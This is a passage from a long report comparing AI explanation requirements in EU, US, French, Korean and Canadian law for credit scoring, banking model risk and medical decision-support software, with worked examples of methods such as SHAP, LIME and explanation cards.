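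*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, and the new regulation doesn't change it. The regulation postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right applies only where a high-risk system is involved, and the rules that define such systems are among those postponed.

A second provision makes the right even harder to use. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Every listed system in use in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody can yet enforce Article 86 against its deployer. A bank that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might owe no explanation under Article 86 even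 in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

A court could read the exception more narrowly. The regulation's recital on Article 111(2) is about providers that keep selling an existing design without new certification, and certification has little to do with whether a bank can explain a refusal. Until a court decides, someone refused a loan by an automated system has a much safer claim under the GDPR.

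Other amendments affect explanation. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Article 26 still requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems. The Commission can limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI in products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption still have to register their systems, but their entries no longer include a summary of the grounds for it. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but consumer groups and journalists cannot, so they will find it harder to spot a provider that has exempted itself on weak grounds.

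The GDPR part of the package is still going through the legislative process, and usd reports that agreement is expected in the first half of 2027. The Commission's proposal would make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made the decision. It would also let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. This second change could affect explanations, because the right applied in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is part of the right of access. A lender might argue that an applicant who wanted evidence for a lawsuit was abusing that right. For now, the new regulation leaves the GDPR's explanation rights unchanged.

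### How well explanation methods fit the duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten explanation methods that work on any type of model with the duties in Article 11, Articles 13 and 14 together, and Article 86. They first decided which properties each duty requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 must be local and short, include the factors that mattered and leave out those that didn't, and stay stable when the input changes slightly, while documentation under Article 11 must describe the whole model in detail.

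The researchers then scored every method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and they changed all of them after reviewing the literature. For each duty, they averaged a method's scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, giving less weight to properties that the law requires only in part.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) ranked first for all three sets of duties. It calculates how much each fact about a person moved her result above or below the average. If a model gives the average applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan and one applicant 40%, SHAP might attribute −12 points to her low savings, −10 to her short employment record and +2 to her lack of other debts, which add up to the difference of −20. Under Article 86, SHAP scored 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. LIME, the method used to tell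 the licensing applicant about her missing documents, scores 0.40 by the same formula.

Sovrano and colleagues state that their scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to the other methods they compared. The ranking did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not do the same for the 1-to-5 ratings, which rest on judgement. For example, they gave SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that SHAP values can be unstable and uninformative when a model is complex.

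A larger problem is that Article 86 covers the deployer's decision, while all ten methods explain only a model's output. If a loan officer saw the 40% estimate, called the applicant's employer and then refused the loan, SHAP could explain the 40% but not the effect of the call. The bank needs a record of what the officer did, which it can keep without any explanation method. With that record, it could explain the system's role even if the model were a black box.

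Existing methods can therefore meet some of these duties better than others. A provider can satisfy much of Articles 11 and 13 with good records, test results, instructions and charts of the model's overall behaviour. For Article 14, an explanation method can give the overseer something to check, but the deployer has to provide the time and authority to disagree with the system. The main elements of a decision under Article 86, and the principles "actually applied" under the GDPR, are the hardest to provide for a black box. A lender using such a model has to rely on an approximation of how it reached a decision, and an applicant cannot easily tell whether that approximation is accurate.

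### Explanation cards

Even an accurate explanation can mislead the person who receives it. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her she would need a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34.

Her plan depends on assumptions that the bank has not confirmed. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable (monotonicity) and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, which Günther and colleagues call stability of the counterfactual. She may also assume that the bank would give the same advice to people like her. With a complex model, all of these assumptions can be false even if the bank's statement is a correct counterfactual.

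Günther and colleagues propose that whoever gives an explanation should attach a card stating which conclusions can safely be drawn from it. To write one, a bank advising an applicant has to find the range in which its advice holds. Here f is the model's score, t is the approval threshold and c is the suggested change to the applicant's file. The bank looks for lower and upper limits around c such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them, then states these limits in plain language.

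Their example uses a decision tree trained on German credit records from the time of the Deutschmark. The card tells an applicant without savings to open a savings account and put 100 DM or more in it. It adds that her housing makes no difference, but that a new job or another dependant might change the result. It also warns that the advice holds only if she does not open a checking account. This last condition would puzzle most applicants. That is a good reason to print it, because a bank that had to tell customers such a thing might reconsider the model.

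Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help organisations meet some of the AI Act's explanation duties. A card would give an applicant a firmer basis for acting than a counterfactual alone. But a decision tree is a favourable example because its regions can be read from its branches. For a large neural network, the safe region may be very small or hard to calculate, and the card would have to warn that the advice might fail after almost any change, which would be accurate but of little use to the applicant. A card also cannot explain the officer's part in the decision.

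### Lists, scores and effects

A list of high-risk uses makes classification predictable. The maker of a hiring tool knows before choosing a model that the tool will probably be high-risk, and can plan for Articles 13 and 14. An outsider can check the classification without seeing a completed questionnaire. A provider can't avoid the high-risk class by earning points for safeguards, as a Canadian department sometimes can, or by answering questions as if unknown risks were absent. It might still try to claim that a hiring tool only does preparatory work, so the Article 6(3) exemption needs the closest scrutiny.

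The entries in Annex III group together decisions with very different stakes. Its single entry for credit scoring covers both a €10 phone contract and a mortgage. A provider has the same duties in both cases, although being refused a mortgage may decide where a family lives, while being refused a phone contract is an annoyance. The employment entry likewise covers software that targets job advertisements and software that helps decide whom to dismiss. Article 86 reduces this problem slightly, because a trivial decision would not affect someone significantly enough to create a right to an explanation, but it does not require a fuller explanation for a mortgage than for a phone contract.

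A score could in principle make that distinction. Canada's score adds little for the person who wants reasons, because it has four levels but only two standards of explanation. It would, however, cover systems that nobody thought to list, such as the licensing tool.

The GDPR's test matches the person's need more closely than either, because it depends on how the decision affects her. But it applies only to automated decisions, and a designer may not know how serious their effects will be until people start using the system. A team in Europe can use the list to plan for the legal minimum, then set its own requirement for each kind of decision the system will support. For the phone contract, a lender might send a short automatic notice giving the main reason and what would change the result. For the mortgage, it could add how much each factor counted, the limits within which its advice holds,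 and a meeting with someone who can reverse the refusal.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, combines a list with an effects test. A system is "high-impact" if it operates in a listed field, such as healthcare, energy, hiring or loan screening, and may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The business responsible must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results and the main criteria behind them, and to outline its training data. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

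The Korean duty applies only as far as explanation is technically feasible, a limit that Article 86 does not contain. A Korean lender with a black-box model could argue that it cannot give a detailed account of its criteria, so choosing a less interpretable model might reduce what it has to explain to the applicant. A European lender with the same model would still have to explain the main elements of the decision, and if it could not, it would have to use a model it could explain.

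## Levels of explanation in banking and insurance

The EU AI Act classifies a lender's credit scoring system as high-risk but does not specify how much detail to give a customer, a compliance officer and an auditor. France's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), proposed a scale for this in a non-binding discussion document. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) defines four levels of explanation and suggests who should get which.

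### From observation to replication

| Level | Question it answers | Evidence it needs | Audiences in the ACPR's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | How does the algorithm work, and what is it for? | A record of outputs for given inputs, or an information sheet on the algorithm, model and data | Customers offered compensation; analysts who check alerts themselves |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplified material from levels 3 and 4, perhaps with counterfactuals, or reasons the model has learned to give | Customers requesting a quote; internal control staff; boards |
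| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work? | Explanation methods run on the model, or a study of the structure of the algorithm, model and data | Auditors |
| 4. Replication | How can someone prove that it works correctly? | A line-by-line review of the code, all the data sets and the model's parameters | Teams that validate capital models |

Explanations at levels 1 and 3 answer almost the same question at different depths, which makes the scale harder to use. Slides hosted by AFIA, the French AI association, phrase the level 1 question more simply as "What does it do?" and the level 3 question as "How does it come to that?"

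The levels describe explanations rather than models, so a bank could explain the same decision tree at level 4 by examining every branch, or at level 1 by saying only that it uses a decision tree and listing the inputs. Dupont and colleagues consider level 1 sufficient where the bank need not, or must not, disclose the details.

Level 4 is the highest level, but it does not necessarily require understanding how the model works. It requires replication, which means reproducing the model's behaviour exactly, and engineers can do this even with a neural network that nobody can follow. Some firms that worked with the ACPR had written their algorithms in several programming languages, sometimes three, as a form of replication. Level 4 is still hard to reach because most models rely on outside software libraries, and a reviewer cannot inspect libraries whose code is secret.

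The scale therefore combines the reasons for a result with the evidence that a system works, which the ICO's guidance keeps separate. A customer who received a complete level 4 file would have proof that the bank had built the model correctly, but she might still not know why it had refused her.

### How audience and business risk set the level

Dupont and colleagues choose the level of explanation based on who will receive it and the risk that arises when AI replaces some or all of a process that people controlled. They give ten examples.

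| Use of AI | Recipient | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing compensation under an insurance contract | Customer | Operational (customer satisfaction) | 1 |
| | Internal control | Operational, compliance, financial | 2 |
| | Auditor | Operational, compliance, financial | 3 |
| Prefilling an insurance quote | Customer | Compliance (misinformation, failure to inform, discrimination) | 2 |
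| | Internal control or internal auditor | Compliance (as above) | 3 |
| Calculating solvency margins | Validation team | Solvency model, compliance | 4 |
| | Board and other governing bodies | Solvency model, compliance | 2 |
| Raising alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst | None, if the analyst works as before | 1 |
| | Internal control | Operational, compliance | 2 |
| | Auditor | Operational, compliance | 3 |

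The solvency example shows how the audience affects the level of explanation. The validation team and the board face the same risks, but the team gets level 4 because it has to test the model, while the board gets level 2 because it has to approve the model.

The two insurance customers get different levels of explanation because the risks differ. A customer requesting a quote gets level 2 because the insurer has a legal duty to tell her why it is offering a particular product. A customer offered compensation gets only level 1 because the ACPR treats the risk as one of customer satisfaction. Yet a low offer after a house fire could harm a customer far more than a poor quote. "Business risk" here means risk to the insurer, so a team that used it to measure harm to customers would explain too little to some of the people who could be harmed most.

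### The workshops behind the scale

The ACPR developed these ideas in 2019 with firms that volunteered to show it their systems. Two banking groups presented tools for detecting financial crime, and their staff needed quite different explanations.

In the first group, screening software compared payments with sanctions lists and raised alerts, many of them false. One team sorted the alerts and passed the difficult ones to a compliance team, which could release or reject the payment. The bank added a neural network that sent the most sensitive alerts straight to the compliance team, reducing the first team's workload by about 10%. The analysts did not need to know why the network had picked an alert, because they could compare the payment with the lists themselves.

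The other group used a model to find suspicious transactions that its existing rules had missed. The share of alerts that led to a report to the authorities doubled. These analysts had no list to check against, so they used explanations to decide whether to pursue an alert. They soon found simple tables of SHAP values inadequate, and the bank held workshops with them, then built a graphical display that was easier to interpret.

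Both groups had compliance analysts working on financial crime, so audience and business risk would not fully account for the difference. It also mattered whether the analyst could check the output without an explanation. The ACPR's table partly allows for this by assigning level 1 only if the analyst's method stays the same.

A third workshop examined credit models, including one for household equipment loans that had to produce a decision within five minutes. The bank used gradient tree boosting, which adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It chose SHAP to explain the results partly because users found its output closest to what they knew from logistic regression. This familiarity probably made the explanations easier to use, but it does not show that they accurately reflect how the model works. The bank also considered counterfactuals,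 but a tree may split applicants at a threshold such as "age < 23.5 years", which would be hard to justify.

A consulting firm avoided having to explain a complex model by using complex models only during design. It built a logistic regression, found that 20% of borrowers accounted for 80% of the prediction error, and used complex models to find where the regression could improve. Experts then wrote simple rules for the groups it had predicted poorly. The finished model combined the regression with these rules, and people could read both.

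The last workshop concerned an insurer that predicted facts about customers' homes, such as the number of rooms, to prefill quotes. The insurer thought customers needed a prompt to check these predictions more than an explanation of them, since a customer who overlooked an error could make a false declaration. Its software had originally ticked the option to insure valuables on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. The insurer's view is compatible with level 2 in the ACPR's table if the explanation covers why the insurer is offering the product, rather than how it predicted the number of rooms.

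### Objections from firms and researchers

The ACPR received 26 written replies to its consultation, from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and research institutes. Dupont (2020), in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*, reports that respondents agreed with the two factors and broadly accepted the levels. Some considered level 4 unattainable in practice and closer to quality assurance than to explanation. Others could not tell where level 2 ended and level 3 began.

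The few respondents who wanted to change the examples all asked for higher levels, including a minimum of level 2 for consumers. Industry consultations rarely produce requests for stricter standards, and these requests support the objection about compensation offers. But many respondents preferred explanations that matched common sense over ones that were more faithful to the model. That preference could lead a bank to give a customer a sensible reason that had little to do with why it refused her.

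In Télécom Paris' *The ACPR's guidelines on explainability* (2020), the researcher Astrid Bertrand called the guidelines the most detailed she had seen for financial services. She welcomed the implication that a bank could use a black box for important functions, since even level 4 does not require anyone to understand its inner workings fully. She also found several gaps:

- The scheme underestimates what the people affected need. A Dutch court had found that individuals have a right to understand a model even when humans validate its recommendations.
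- It does not specify how firms should store the decision logs that explanations may depend on, although storage is costly and can conflict with duties to delete personal data.
- It does not consider other regulators, such as the French data protection authority, which may want to check models for discrimination.

Bertrand summarises the ACPR's scheme as level 1 for consumers, levels 2 to 3 for internal control and typically level 4 for auditors, but the ACPR's table gives consumers level 1 or 2 and auditors level 3. Her reading is understandable, because the ACPR's text stresses that auditors need technically accurate detail. Because a specialist can arrive at different levels from those in the table, a bank should record the evidence each audience will receive as well as the level number.

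### Nine hidden models: the 2021 tech sprint

The ACPR tested explanation methods in June and July 2021 at a competition described in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence* (Dupont, 2022). Four banks had trained models to predict which personal loans would default. The ACPR hid the models behind an interface, so teams could submit a borrower's details and receive a predicted probability of default but could not see the code or the training data.

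| Black box | Contents | Input variables |
|---|---|---|
| A | A boosted-tree model, a neural network, and a combination of boosted trees and a random forest | 7 |
| B | A regulatory model built from several logistic regressions, and two random forests | 63 |
| C | A random forest | 322 |
| D | A boosted-tree model and a combination of three such models | 8 |

Professionals from banks and technology firms took part, along with researchers and students. Each of the two sessions lasted two days and had about a dozen teams. The teams had to explain individual predictions and each model's overall behaviour, with a bonus for assessing fairness. They did not have to judge whether the models were accurate or their predictions justified. Each team had five minutes to present its work to a jury of executives from the ACPR and the Banque de France, and one team acted out its explanations.

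SHAP was the most prominent method, although it took a long time to run on complex models. Many teams trained a simpler model to imitate the opaque one. To make the results easier to follow, some described how a model treated typical borrowers, while others grouped borrowers whose results depended on the same factors. One team looked for the smallest set of facts that, when held fixed, almost always kept the prediction the same, so that it could omit the rest.

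The teams disagreed about whether explanations should focus on facts a borrower could change. Some argued that if age contributed to a refusal, the bank should tell the borrower, because lenders are not allowed to base decisions systematically and exclusively on age.

The number of inputs was the main source of difficulty, more than the type of model. A random forest could be as hard to explain as a more complex combination of models when teams could only query it from outside. Few teams attempted the fairness question, and identifying the type of algorithm in a black box was extremely difficult.

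Black box B was a harder puzzle. Its two random forests differed only in their training data. The organisers had given one of them extra examples of borrowers who defaulted without any earlier banking incident. That model placed less weight on past incidents, but a difference in model structure could have produced the same pattern, and the puzzle was too hard to solve in the time available.

Dupont concludes that auditors need a range of methods and must adapt them as they go, and that presenting an explanation well matters as much as generating it. In his report, he restates the four levels but does not assess them or assign one to any team's work, so the competition tested explanation methods rather than the scale.

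An auditor can reach level 3, the level the ACPR suggests for auditors, by running explanation methods on a model or by studying the algorithm and data. The puzzle in black box B suggests that an auditor who only runs explanation methods could miss a bias introduced through the training data. A bank's requirement for auditors should therefore include access to the data. However, the time limit was only two days, and a real audit team would have longer.

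### Scrutiny by importance to the bank

Banks decided how closely to examine a model long before the ACPR's scale. Model risk management is the practice of identifying, testing and monitoring the models a bank relies on, in proportion to the damage they could do. US regulators issued influential guidance on this practice in 2011 and replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026.

Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, a bank first assesses a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is for, and models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk get more weight. The bank then considers inherent risk, which rises with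 complexity, poor data and the number of assumptions.

A highly material model warrants rigorous testing and challenge by independent experts. The bank may only need to list an immaterial one, monitor its performance and watch for changes that could make it material. If a bank uses one model for $20 billion of mortgages and another for $20 million of small emergency loans, the mortgage model will get far more scrutiny, although someone refused an emergency loan may be unable to pay her rent. Like the ACPR's business risk, materiality measures importance to the firm. It is a sensible way to allocate validators' time, but a team should not use it to decide what to tell applicants.

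The guidance does not require any particular level of interpretability. It mentions interpretability measures and comparison against other models as practical ways to check that a model's design is sound. Regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law.

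The revised interagency guidance on model risk management covers conventional credit models in detail but excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. These are the systems that people find hardest to explain. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about them. For now, each bank has to decide for itself how to control them.

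### The case for accepting less explainable models

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) compares such guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. It was published in September 2025 by the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability outright, but most imply it because they require work that people can hardly do with a model they cannot follow. Boards must understand models well enough to challenge them, developers must document the models' logic, and validators must judge whether the models are conceptually sound.

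A 2021 booklet for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the US, was one of the more explicit texts. It called for a judgement on whether a model's explainability suited its use. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that US banking agencies rescinded the booklet in April 2026, along with 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

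Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that tiering by model risk demands the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings stricter requirements. Canada's questionnaire for government systems has a similar problem, since an opaque algorithm adds points to the score. Buying models from suppliers adds to the difficulty. In a UK survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. The Emirati rules treat a third-party model that a firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, while the Japanese rules let firms validate such a model with the best information available.

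Explanation methods cannot reliably fill the gap either. Methods such as LIME and SHAP can produce unfaithful and unstable explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that an explanation also may not hold for a wider population, and that a misleading one can look plausible. There is no accepted test of whether an explanation is correct or complete. Large language models are even harder to explain because they can answer the same question differently each time, and the reasoning they write out may not reflect how they reached the answer.

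Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators set explainability standards according to the risk of each use and consider waivers. Developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. A model that fell slightly short of the standard could still be used if it performed "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives. The firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen data governance and human oversight, and install automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme conditions. When such models are used to calculate regulatory capital, supervisors could limit them to certain types of exposure or set a stricter floor on the bank's capital requirement.

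This resembles the argument of Doshi-Velez and Kim that thorough validation can reduce the need for explanation. The argument is strongest where a bank can compare predictions with results, such as when it forecasts losses on existing loans. It is weaker for refusals, because a bank usually cannot learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank therefore has the least evidence of the system's performance for the applicants who most want reasons. A supervisor's waiver also could not remove an applicant's separate legal right to an explanation.

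Regulators in Canada and Singapore refer more explicitly to the audience for an explanation. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, said in its draft guideline on model risk that validation should ensure a model is understandable to the relevant stakeholders. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. A 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, bases the level of explainability on what needs explaining, the audience, the materiality of the use and the complexity of the model. Under principles issued by Singapore's central bank, firms should let customers ask about AI decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025 the bank consulted on guidelines under which firms would also rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far they rely on it.

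### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whatever method they use to decide. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an applicant must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. This duty is a norm of the lending domain written into law, and it applies regardless of how important the model is to the bank.

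The official commentary on Regulation B describes ways for a lender to select reasons from a scoring table. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, using the average either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
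| Income | 40 | 38 | None | 45 | 5 |
| Time in job | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| Existing debt | 25 | 30 | 5 | 27 | 2 |
| Payment record | 15 | 29 | 14 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 90 | 122 | | 140 | |

When she is compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is her time in the job, followed by her payment record and debt. When she is compared with all applicants, her main problem is her payment record, followed by her time in the job and income. Both lists are accurate, but they would lead her to work on different things. SHAP makes a similar comparison for models that have no points table, so its results also depend on the choice of baseline.

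The notice can also be very brief. According to the commentary, the lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the notice has to give Attribute Identity but not Attribute Use. This would be a modest version of level 2 on the ACPR's scale, and it does not tell the applicant what change would get her the loan.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, had issued two circulars on how the duty applied to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) barred lenders from ticking a reason on the bureau's sample form when none of the listed reasons was accurate. If a model refused someone because of late rent, for example, the lender could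 not choose the nearest item on the form.

The bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows. It also withdrew the later circular, which is listed in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The circulars had only interpreted the law, so lenders must still give reasons. But lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply that duty to AI, nor do applicants have a text to quote.

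Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three amendments, none of which concerns refusal notices. The most important removes the effects test, under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the changes on 29 October. While the amendments stand, an applicant who learns that a seemingly neutral factor led to her refusal can do less with that reason.

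Explanation requirements in banking were still in dispute in November 2026. The Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records could act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A borrower's rights after being refused credit depend partly on how the lender obtained these records. In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets criticised the OCC for ignoring the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons.

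From 1 January 2027, Colorado will also require banks to disclose that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Showing applicants the data goes further than Regulation B, under which an applicant who sees only "payment record" cannot tell whether the record is wrong. But with a model like the tech sprint's black box C, she would have 322 facts to read, and she would still need the federal notice to know which to check first.

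## Explanation requirements in medicine and aviation

Explanations in medicine and aviation are mainly meant to help prevent harm, whereas lenders explain refusals mainly so that applicants can contest them or improve their chances. A medical or aviation team therefore has to ask whether other evidence, such as a clinical trial, would prevent harm better.

### Explanation as evidence for safety

Developers of safety-critical systems often write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The evidence for a diagnostic tool might include test results, a record of how the team chose its training data, and a plan for monitoring it. In the York guidance, Ward treats interpretability as one of several ways to provide this assurance. A team therefore needs interpretability most where the other evidence for a claim is weak.

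The explanations the team needs also depend on whether it must prevent, predict or investigate accidents. To prevent them, developers look for weaknesses before release, and a global explanation can help by exposing gaps in the training data. To predict them, operators need to know the conditions in which the model performs badly so they can restrict its use or watch it more closely. After an accident, investigators need a local explanation of what the system did, which they can get only if the system kept adequate records.

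*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), also from York, matches the timing and kind of explanation to the person who needs it.

| Person | Purpose | Timing | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Decide whether to approve the system | Before use | Global |
| Clinician or other expert user | Decide whether to act on a prediction | With the prediction | Local, plus a global account of the model |
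| Patient or other person affected | Challenge a prediction | With the decision or afterwards | Local |
| Accident investigator | Find out what went wrong and prevent a repeat | After the event | Local and global |

They doubt that explanations during a journey would help the driver of a highly automated car much. They suggest that a more powerful model might be justifiable if investigators could still analyse its behaviour after an incident. Their view still allows for a warning like the one in the cyclist example.

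McDermid and colleagues also give an example where good test results were not enough. They trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour, using records from 1,839 admissions for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing. The networks were 86.5% and 87.1% accurate. They scored 0.94 and 0.93 on a second measure, which reflects how well a model ranks patients who are ready above those who are not. A hospital would have had little reason to prefer either network on performance alone.

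The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, a post hoc method that scores each input by comparing a network's response with its response to a neutral reference case. The first network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, while the second gave more to gender and age. The first also relied more on facts clinicians normally consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode.

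McDermid and colleagues caution that the first network is not necessarily less biased, because removing protected characteristics from a model rarely removes the risk of bias. They see the scores as a way for a regulator to decide what to ask. The scores also don't establish that the first network is safer, because a model can match clinical habits and still do worse on new patients, which only further testing would reveal.

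Explanation methods can show which inputs a model weighted heavily, but they cannot justify the choices its developers made. For example, the developers of a self-driving car may accept more false alarms about pedestrians in order to miss fewer real ones. An explanation method can reveal the effects of that choice, but the developers have to defend it. An assurance case should therefore include the developers' reasons as well as the output of any explanation method.

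### The FDA's independent-review test

In the United States, medical software may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations for themselves, which gives developers an unusual reason to explain those recommendations. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets it in non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version is dated 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued earlier that month.

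To qualify, software must meet four criteria, which FDA (2026) sets out:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

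The fourth criterion concerns explanation. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying the information it needs, and describing in plain language how they built and validated it. That description should cover the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the software suits her patients. The software should also give her relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected data.

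Much of this is evidence about the software rather than an account of its inner workings. In the ICO's terms, it is mostly data explanation and safety and performance explanation, with a limited rationale. The FDA wants this information even if the software is complex or proprietary. At a public briefing recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff said that even software built on a large language model may pass if it lets a clinician review the basis of its recommendations.

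Two of the FDA's examples illustrate the standard. The first, which meets it, is software that suggests follow-up options for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and daily step count. It shows the doctor how it collects and analyses these data, compares the patient with similar people, and flags days with no step count.

In the second example, software reads a woman's medical record, including the report on her latest mammogram (a breast X-ray), and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and provided a summary of its performance. It fails because the doctor cannot tell what information it considered, whether the training and validation data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. The FDA does not think a large data set and a performance summary make up for this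 missing information.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it is a medical device subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. Explanation and regulatory scrutiny are therefore partial substitutes in American medicine. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply both evidence for authorities and information for deployers.

Explaining its output does not always exempt software from device regulation. Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, however clearly it presents its reasoning. The Norwegian tool that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from a video would probably fail for this reason, even though its graph helped clinicians check the score. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers fails the third criterion, even if it explains them well.

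The test is also weak because it concerns what developers intend clinicians to be able to do, and a doctor might never open even a well-written account of the software's method. The guidance says some developers may need usability testing, but FDA staff at the briefing had no specific recommendations for how to do it. A team could give clinicians realistic cases, some with wrong recommendations, and record how many of the errors they notice.

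### When there is no time to review

Under the FDA's guidance, software intended for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which may lead a clinician to follow bad advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt her. The concern is reasonable, but the only source the guidance cites for it is a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which is weak evidence about clinicians today.

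The guidance contrasts pairs of similar tools to show the effect of urgency. In each pair below, the less urgent tool gives a single recommendation or estimate. The FDA would normally count a single output as directing the clinician's judgement, but it does not intend to enforce device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

| Less urgent use: no enforcement intended | More urgent use: regulated as a device |
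|---|---|
| Predicting future heart and circulation problems | Predicting such a problem in the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Choosing one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

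In the first pair, even if both predictions came from a short scoring table that any doctor could read, the urgent one would still fail. Interpretability makes no difference if the doctor cannot use it in time. The patient at risk within 24 hours probably has more at stake, yet the FDA relies less on explanation in her case and more on its own oversight. This matches the ICO's advice on urgent decisions.

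The boundary is unclear. FDA staff said at the briefing that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still pass, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the FDA still has not specified when a decision counts as time-critical. A hospital could settle this for its own purposes by comparing how long clinicians take to review the basis of a recommendation with how long they have to act.

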